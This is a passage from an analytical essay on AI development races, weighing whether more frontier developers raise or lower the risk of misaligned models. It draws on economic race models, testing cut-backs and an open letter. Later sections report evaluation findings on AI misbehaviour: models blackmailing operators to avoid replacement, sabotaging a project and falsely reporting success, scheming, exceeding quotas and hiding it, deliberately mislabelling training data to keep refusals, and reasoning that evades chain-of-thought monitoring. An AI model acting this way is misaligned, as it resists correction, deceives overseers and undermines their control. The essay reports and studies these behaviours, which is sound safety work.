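If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's, both settle on a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. If one team then cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster would now be one percentage point more likely, so it would also lose 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change.

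With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness seldom hurts it. It loses only 0.002 from the same cut, and the teams keep cutting safety until it falls to 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. A single team, with no rival to beat, would take every precaution.

At these settings, the risk is higher if the teams know more about their skill:

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
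|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% |

There are exceptions to both patterns. If µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because differences in skill usually decide the race. If µ is high and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can reduce the risk. With a µ of 10, the formula gives a risk of about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only unskilled teams skimp on safety and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others. If µ and enmity are both low, knowing everyone's skill can be safer than teams knowing only their own, though knowing no one's skill, including their own, is safer still.

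In this model, teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. No team can find a fault in another's system, so the model leaves out the main benefit that supporters of rivalry claim. It explains why a developer might knowingly take fewer precautions, but it can't predict how many faults the developer would overlook as a result.

### When rivals hold back

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two countries in which a lead makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The less a small lead matters, the less a country gains by cutting corners, which usually makes the race safer.

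Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to see each other's progress. They may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are almost level and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this openness is safer than each country knowing only its own progress, unless a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. In their main example, openness stops being safer at about the point where cutting safety by a tenth of its full range would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

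The leading AI companies can all test each other's released models, and they know the race is close. So far, a lead of a few weeks has not decided it, which is a reason for hope under this model of competition. That could change if AI that improves AI gave one company a permanent lead. Companies would then have the most reason to cut testing just as their models became most capable.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would hold back without a government making them. In their model, safety research advances steadily, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is small, both race. If it is large, the leader goes beyond what is safe only up to a limit, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the danger is moderate, either pattern can last.

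*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simpler game with the same three zones. If players can only choose to be always safe or always unsafe, unsafe development is the only stable outcome when its chance of ruin is below about 52%. Safe development is the only stable outcome when that chance is above about 92%, and either can be stable in between. When people played the game, those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

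Players in these games know how large the danger is, but a developer whose model has a hidden fault does not, and may race as though the danger were small. Finding misalignment and telling competitors about it could therefore slow the race. However, the most advanced models today are unreleased, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

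Competition can even make a firm too slow to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it privately first. A release shows whether the system is safe, and since the two systems are similar, each firm may wait to learn from its rival's release. Firms are more likely to rush when the first to release gains a larger share of the market. They are also more likely to rush when their systems are more alike, because a firm whose own system is safe then expects its competitor's to be safe too. Waiting for a rival to release first would help only with faults that show up in ordinary use, and the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does any more harm.

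### How much time is at stake

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how racing affects development time and the chance of catastrophe. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates that under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

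The improvement comes from what safety researchers learn in the extra time. In Gan's model, each year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. That figure is a guess fitted to the scenario, and the result depends heavily on it. If researchers learned nothing, going slowly would mostly mean living with dangerous models for longer.

A few more weeks with a finished model therefore let testers run more of the tests they already have. Months or years between models also give researchers time to invent better tests, which matters more if models can recognise the existing ones.

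In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder, at least if the total danger at a given speed stays the same. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, companies race even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

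But Gan's slow path does not require the three companies to merge. A common limit on the share of computing power they spend on research slows them down. A company that adopted the limit alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partway. Gan also expects little from the safety accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Its audits could reduce risk, but it sets no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

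### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with newer models, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that sources attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

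This is good evidence that competition can shorten testing, though it comes from one company. It is harder to tell whether the shorter testing missed anything. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A week of testing would probably have missed them. However, these were things the model could do, not signs that it was pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster, which is plausible for existing tests, but people still need time to think of new ones.

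METR also said it had relatively little time with o3, one of the models in question, though it still caught o3 cheating on some of its tasks. More time would not have fixed every problem. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other results looked good.

Releases have also come closer together. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A company can test several models at once, so each may have been tested for longer than the gaps between releases. Google also limited one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users at first, which gave the company a chance to notice problems before a wider release.

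Quick releases do leave developers less time to apply what they learn from one model to the next. If Google had taken as long to trace a fault as OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face intrusion, the fault could have been present in all four releases before anyone understood it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one is also far shorter than Amodei himself recommends. Reuters linked this gap to investors as well as competitors, so removing the competitors might close only part of it.

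### Asking to be slowed down

People inside the companies say that competition makes it hard to stop. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

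The letter argued that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown. The Decoder notes that the letter did not call for a pause and that its signatories disagree among themselves. Meta's own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with calls to slow down, according to Semafor.

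The signatories are in a good position to know how much pressure they are under. But the letter contains no examples of a company shortening tests or missing faults, and it is mainly about the future, when AI may do most AI research.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

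So the best tool for noticing misalignment is getting weaker while models get stronger. Testing for longer with the same tool would not solve this, but a slower pace might give researchers time to repair or replace the tool. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This is unusually direct evidence that competition affects what a developer works on as well as how fast.

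The essay did not announce a slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that it appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, OpenAI published another post saying its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own.

Amodei called for a slowdown that month too, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him. Each of these rivals could gain from the others' restraint, yet they all want a common limit, so they probably do feel unable to slow down alone. They may also want to protect their lead, as critics suspect. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing and lobbying for the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or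 defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Companies have also shown they can stop without a shared rule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic has also delayed its next model.

OpenAI had a strong reason to act because its models had broken into another company and the public knew about it. It might be less willing to stop over an ambiguous result that nobody outside the company had heard about. Despite its pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after it disclosed the intrusion. Anthropic argued in June that if one company paused alone, this would mainly change who leads the field. It said a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same terms and be able to check that the others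 had stopped (Quartz, 2026).

### Would one developer end the racing?

Merging the American companies would end the race between them, but teams inside the merged project might still compete to have their own methods used in the next big training run. A team that reported a fault in its model could lose its chips to another team. This is probably a milder problem than competition between companies, because the teams would share the credit for success and one manager could give them all the same testing period.

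China is harder to deal with. If it responded by merging its own developers, two national projects would replace many companies, and they might be more hostile to each other than the companies had been. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. When nobody knows anyone's skill, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. That product is 2 both for five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and for two national projects with an enmity of 1, so with a µ of 1 both races carry a 50% chance of disaster.

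*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between countries, finds that hostility matters most when the country behind is capable. If that country is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader, it will wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology. China's developers are capable and only months behind, so an American project that made China more hostile could push them to take more risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that such a race would make it much harder for the two countries to collaborate on safety research. It would also encourage secrecy, so a Chinese laboratory that found a dangerous fault would be less likely to warn an American one.

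The main reply is that a larger lead gives developers more time to look for faults. Suppose the American companies are 12 months from AGI and China's are 16 months from it. If pooling chips and staff cut the American time by a quarter, to nine months, the lead would grow from four months to seven. The combined project could then spend several months investigating a suspicious model and still finish first.

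That time would come when it was most useful. Forethought thinks safety work is particularly valuable between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligence, because that is when AI first threatens human survival. Gan's scenario similarly puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month race. A project with a four-month lead could more than double the length of that final period by saving its lead until then.

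But the lead might not grow. If China also merged its developers and cut its time by a quarter, it would need 12 months instead of 16. The American lead would shrink to three months, less than before either country merged its developers, and both countries would reach AGI sooner. Forethought's best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify.

Forethought also lists reasons why the American project might not speed up much. It would probably be more bureaucratic, it might innovate less without competitors, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. China could also erase much of the American lead by stealing a model's weights. The weights would be harder to steal from a single well-protected project, but China would have more reason to try.

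Even a secure lead helps only if the project's leaders are willing to use it up by slowing down. Forethought warns that this would be politically harder at the crucial time for a project founded to beat China. Members of the present administration have already put speed first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was talking about military AI, but a national project might well answer to people who share his view. The government does accept some delays, and made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but that did not slow a project of its own.

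The Manhattan Project was a single national developer, but it still hurried. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. The work did not slow down after Germany gave up on building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning this, but almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

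Good intelligence about China might therefore slow an American project as much as a larger lead would, if someone had the authority to act on it. Congress could also decide before the project began how much of any lead the project must spend on testing. Agreement would be easier then, because no one would yet know which model the rule would delay.

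## More projects to fail, more checkers to notice

Even if no developer rushed, the number of developers would still matter. Each additional project is another chance for someone to build a misaligned model, but it also adds people who might notice a misaligned model built elsewhere.

### Drawing from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

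In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) applied the idea to a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. Aaron Scher, commenting on Forethought's paper about a single Western project, applied it to a handful of developers. Each project is like a draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned AI systems. If each draw carries a 5% risk of misalignment, as in Scher's example, five independent draws carry a 23% risk of at least one misaligned system. The risk would grow with the number of projects even without racing, though racing would make it worse.

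Scher wants as few AI projects as possible because a misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned one could do good. This argument depends on attack being easier than defence. Scher argues that people are easy to kill and that an AI might gain control just by threatening a small number of them. Superintelligent AI might also pack a century of technological progress into five years, and aligned systems would then have to defend against every lethal technology that resulted. Scher concedes that killing everyone with today's technology would be hard and that some defences would work, but most of those defences, such as controlling who can use advanced chips, look a lot like centralising AI development.

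The urn argument depends on the number of risky models, not the number of owners. A monopoly that trained five new models a year would draw from the urn as often as five companies that trained one each. Scher would have developers inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when they were confident of the result. A supervisor that licensed every large training run could impose the same process on several companies. Scher would call regulation that extensive a form of centralisation, while Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, reserves the term for a single project that does all the pre-training. Unlike a single project, licensed companies could still check one another's models.

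### One sound project may be enough

Rose Hadshar, the paper's other author, answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so going from one project to two or three might not increase the risk. Davidson added that one responsible developer could share a reliable alignment method with everyone, as well as publish evidence of power-seeking or show that careful development is affordable.

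Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The two successful projects could use their aligned systems to test the other three. If each of the five had an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, the chance of all five failing would be about 8%, compared with 60% for a single project.

Scher accepted that one good project might save the rest but did not think it very likely without centralisation. Scher estimated a 75% chance that a company sharing a reliable alignment method would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for sharing evidence of power-seeking and 20% for sharing affordable good practice. Scher also doubted that a company would share a reliable alignment method, having seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products.

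Davidson guessed that one good project outweighs a bad one at current capabilities and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world. The Hugging Face intrusion in July caused no catastrophe, which fits the first part of that guess. But Davidson wrote before AI models were finding weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, so the reversal may be closer than it seemed. In a later exchange, Davidson was more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

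### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island where each citizen builds the stretch of dike on their own land. The sea comes in at the weakest stretch, so the island is only as safe as its least careful citizen makes it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes it as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is each person's contribution and X is the protection everyone gets.

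In a best-shot problem, only the largest contribution counts, so X = max xᵢ. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters.

If one escaped model could cause a disaster, preventing escapes depends on the developer who is worst at it, so a wide range of ability among developers is dangerous. A wide range is useful among checkers, because only one of them has to notice the fault in a particular model, provided that someone acts on the warning.

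In Scher's hypothetical example, hackers have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project. If there were three projects with different security, and hackers had only a 33% chance against each, they would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Theft matters for misalignment too, because whoever steals a model may run it without any monitoring.

The two problems also create different incentives. Varian finds that in a weakest-link problem, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the whole system is. Adding parties makes the system less reliable, since a newcomer may care even less. In a best-shot problem, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments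 that people free-ride least in weakest-link problems and most in best-shot ones.

Five developers may supply fewer than five checkers, because each can rely on someone else to do the tedious work of testing other companies' models. Varian's economic model leaves out competitors' commercial motive to expose each other's faults, though that motive may be weak for the most dangerous faults.

Varian also finds that the best liability rule depends on the type of problem. In a weakest-link problem, making a party pay for any harm, however careful it was, does not generally produce the right amount of care. It works better for a court to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. For AI, the court would have to decide how much testing a careful developer should do, and a regulator could help with that.

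### The unilateralist's curse

Several well-meaning developers can also do worse than one because they judge the same evidence differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe groups in which any member can take an action alone. Each member wants what is best for everyone and relies on their own judgement. The group will act too often because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough to trigger the action, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

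The clearest example is from Australia. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but only one person had to think it was a good idea. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N people has a probability e of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, e is about 16%, and four people are enough to raise that chance to about 50%.

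Something similar could happen if five developers saw the same odd behaviour in their newest models. Four might stop using them while the fifth, whose tests happened to give the most reassuring results, carried on. Scher points out that the urn argument differs because it doesn't require disagreement. Even if all five developers agreed that a model carried a 5% risk, each time one of them built it would add to the total risk.

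People who know about the curse can compensate for it by pooling their evidence, voting or insisting on stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person who alone can act should do so if they estimate that the benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above zero by about the size of a typical error. Developers should likewise demand better evidence of safety when they have more rivals, but racing encourages them to accept less.

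A group can also avoid the curse without merging. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. If any of five checkers could halt a model, they would halt too many safe ones, but that is a better mistake than missing a misaligned one. A pause that requires every developer's agreement would happen too rarely, because one optimistic developer can prevent it.

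A person acting alone can also reveal a hidden problem. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong. Evidence of a dangerous fault is likewise more likely to come out if more people have seen it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession.

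In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks that institutions usually keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects can pass it on because many later tests check for them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three categories. AI developers also have later checks, such as monitoring during use, but these may come too late if a model does its harm inside the company.

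### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how the extra projects and extra checkers weigh against each other. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks.

Suppose a project's model has a 10% chance (p) of being misaligned, and a checker has a 40% chance (m) of missing the misalignment. With one project and one checker, the chance of an undetected misaligned model is p × m = 4%.

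Now take five projects, with all five developers checking every model. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular fault is m⁵, or about 0.01. The chance that at least one misaligned model gets through is:

1 − (1 − p × m⁵)⁵ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

The five projects are more likely than a single project to produce a misaligned model (41% against 10%), but the extra checking more than makes up for it.

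The result changes if the checkers share a blind spot. Let c be the chance that a fault is of a kind that every checker would miss. Each checker still misses 0.4 of all faults, so the chance of missing any other kind is q = (m − c) ÷ (1 − c). If c is 0.2, q is 0.25. The chance that all five miss a fault, M, is then:

M = c + (1 − c) × q⁵ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.201

The chance that at least one misaligned model gets through is 1 − (1 − p × M)⁵, or about 9.6%. That is more than twice the risk with one project, because there are five times as many models, but five checkers only halve the chance of missing each fault.

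The five checkers break even if they cut that chance to about a fifth, from 0.4 to 0.08, which happens when c, the shared blind spot, is about 0.076. If c is larger, one project with one checker is safer than five projects that all check each other.

So far, we have assumed that each project's model is misaligned independently of the others. Suppose instead that all five are misaligned together or not at all, perhaps because every developer uses the same flawed training method. If the checkers also share the blind spot of 0.2, the chance that a fault gets through falls to about p × M, or 2%. But then all five projects fail at once, leaving no sound project to supply a better method or a defence. The chance that all five models are misaligned also rises to 1 in 10, from 1 in 100,000 when faults are independent.

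| Arrangement | Chance that any fault gets through |
|---|---|
| One project, one checker | 4% |
| Five projects, five independent checkers | 0.5% |
| Five projects, five checkers with a shared blind spot of 0.2 | 9.6% |
| The same, but all five models are misaligned together or not at all | 2% |
| Five projects, each checked only by its own developer | 18% |
| One project, five checkers with a shared blind spot of 0.2 | 2% |

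The risk can also be lowest with an intermediate number of projects. If every developer checks every model and c is 0.08, the risk is 4.0% with one project, 3.8% with two, 3.5% with three and 4.8% with six. Davidson preferred two projects to six partly because of racing, but a shared blind spot can make two safer than six even without racing.

### Access, racing and in-house checkers

Rivals seldom see one another's unreleased models, so having five developers does not usually give each model five checkers. If each developer checks only its own model, the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.04)⁵, or 18%, the worst result in the table. Even if the checkers are independent, each of the five models needs at least three to bring the risk below 4%. Outside evaluators could provide the missing checks if they had access early enough.

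Racing could also make checkers miss more. If the checkers were independent, each checker's miss rate could rise from 0.4 to about 0.6 before five projects lost their advantage over one unhurried project. But they might not stay independent, because racing companies might all skip the same slow test and miss whatever it would have found. That would enlarge their shared blind spot, which does more damage than the same increase in separate mistakes.

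A single project could hire several checkers too. With five checkers and a shared blind spot of 0.2, its risk would be about 2%. In this calculation, one project with five checkers always does better than five projects with five equally good checkers, because it has the same amount of checking and fewer models to check.

The argument for rivals therefore depends on their checkers being better or much more independent than a monopoly's. If the monopoly's five checkers shared a blind spot of 0.2, the rivals' shared blind spot would have to be below about 0.03 to give a lower risk. A gap that large is possible if a single project's staff all learn the same methods or are afraid to contradict their managers, but it is much less likely if rival developers copy one another's tests.

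The calculation also treats any fault that gets through as a disaster, though other developers might contain it. With five projects and a shared blind spot of 0.2, other developers would have to contain nearly 60% of such failures to cut the risk from 9.6% to the single project's 4%. This assumes that nobody could contain a failure at the single project. Hadshar is more worried about one misaligned system with no equals than about misaligned systems in a world that also has powerful aligned ones. Scher doubts that building an aligned system three months before someone else builds a misaligned one would help much.

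Containment would also depend on a quick warning. In July, a rival that wanted to help Hugging Face would not have known at first whose model was involved.

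## Have rivals found each other's failures?

Frontier developers have formally tested each other's models once. In June and July 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their results on the same day in August. Companies have also tested competitors' models without an agreement, and some of their employees have criticised competitors in public. This short record gives some idea of whether rivals find faults that nobody else would.

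### The 2025 exchange

All six models were already on sale, so no result could have prevented their release. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the interface that any paying programmer can use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, because these would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI's most relevant tests used 13 scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, to look for scheming, which includes lying and deliberately underperforming. In one, an AI agent can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. In another, the agent's research funding depends on a test score staying below a certain level, and the agent can plant a bug in the scoring program. OpenAI ran every scenario 100 times and counted how often each model schemed.

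o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least. Claude Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than with it off, and o4-mini did about as badly. Neither company's models were clearly better overall, even though OpenAI had developed most of the scenarios by looking for ones that its own smaller models failed.

OpenAI also read the models' reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote that openly, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while deceiving. In one scenario, Opus 4 used a loophole to exceed its computing quota and, when questioned, planned a technical explanation that would avoid admitting this. A company that had only monitored models like o3 might not notice such reasoning, so it can learn from examining a competitor's model.

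Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported Anthropic's half of the exchange. They used AI agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models and with Claude, and built scenarios by hand that gave a model a motive and an opportunity to do harm. Their main findings were:

- GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with serious crimes, including terrorist attacks.
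- Every model was sometimes sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. In an example from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, GPT-4.1 congratulated a user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication and claimed to make streetlights go out by walking beneath them.
- Every model would at least sometimes blackmail its simulated operator to stay in operation. In one set of scenarios, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.
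- Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, mostly because they were more capable agents in general.

Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, a result that The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* highlighted. So neither company used the exchange simply to make its own products look better, which is what Forethought expects rivals to want.

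### How much of it was new

OpenAI doesn't name any serious fault that it learned about from Anthropic. It was already working on misuse and sycophancy, and its own tests had also shown its reasoning models doing well. It did find some of Anthropic's scenarios novel, such as those about whistleblowing, spiritual conversations and bizarre behaviour.

OpenAI's claim that it already knew about the sycophancy is easy to believe, although any company has a reason to say it knew about its faults and outsiders can't check. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update that April, as VentureBeat noted in its coverage of the exchange. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

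In October 2023, 18 months before OpenAI released the update, researchers at its rival Anthropic published a study that found sycophancy in five AI assistants, including GPT-4. They also released their test questions, which gave OpenAI a way to measure the fault, but Anthropic could not make OpenAI use them.

Anthropic probably learned more about Opus 4's scheming than OpenAI learned about blackmail. Anthropic had already reported blackmail and whistleblowing by Opus 4 when it released the model in May, but the scheming scenarios and the observation about the model's guarded reasoning came from OpenAI.

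Both companies had trouble using their own tools on each other's models. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-based setup that OpenAI does not recommend, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models look worse. It also relied heavily on Claude to score the results. In its misuse tests, OpenAI used an automatic grader that often marked a safe reply as a failure if the model declined tactfully instead of flatly refusing, which affected Claude's replies most. After checking many of those replies by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own best ones came from the grader.

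### From one model to sixteen

Anthropic has also tested rival models without asking their developers. In the release notes for Claude Opus 4, it described a scenario in which the model reads emails implying that an engineer will soon replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. According to Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic then published further research emphasising that the problem was not unique to its own models.

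That study, from June 2025, covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Anthropic placed each one in a fictional company as an agent with access to email. In the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models also helped with corporate espionage. In its summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had designed the scenarios to leave a model few other ways to achieve its goals, and that it knew of no such case outside a test.

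The study worked rather like an airworthiness directive for AI models. Anthropic could do it within weeks because it didn't need anyone's permission. But Anthropic used only public access, and it released its code so others could repeat the work.

A follow-up a year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), shows both the value of such tests and how hard they are to interpret. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations wrote the paper. In the paper's most striking scenario, a model works as a research agent on a fictional project at its own developer. The project will remove the internal patterns that let an AI reflect on itself. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it.

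Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly substituted a file full of zeros for the one that specified what to remove, so the procedure had no effect. It then reported a successful run and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs total. Several of those ten interfered without permission but told the team.

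Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results. They refined the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might misbehave just as often in a scenario tailored to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that the model might be in a test.

A rival's test deserves this caution even if the tester is honest. In another scenario, a company founder asks an agent to alter records that are evidence of fraud. DeepSeek V4 tampered with them in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A competitor could choose scenarios that its own models handle well, and readers would find it hard to tell.

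Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic also tested the company's own models. They asked AI models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions, and told them that the answer would affect future training. In the transcripts, a Claude model refused on ethical grounds to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases when the correct one would have trained future models not to refuse, but in only 17% when it would have encouraged refusal. Judges from other companies were wrong in at most 14% of cases when the correct label would have discouraged refusal, though the team had picked transcripts about subjects on which Claude was likely to have strong views.

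It can be risky for a developer to grade its tests with its own model, as Anthropic largely did in 2025. Lynch and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify most of the behaviour in their study. If there were only one developer, it would have no competitor's model to use.

### Public criticism of xAI

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. Earlier that week, users had caught xAI's chatbot praising Hitler on X. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

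The criticism may have led xAI to publish the model card sooner, though many other people were also pressing the company. Barak and Marks had noticed a missing document, not a fault in the model. Anyone could see that it was missing, but their jobs gave their complaint more weight. OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, and Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

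Barak also wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Others in his position may have kept quiet for the same reason.

### A discovery that began outside the companies

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, mostly from nonprofits and universities, made an important discovery using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them.

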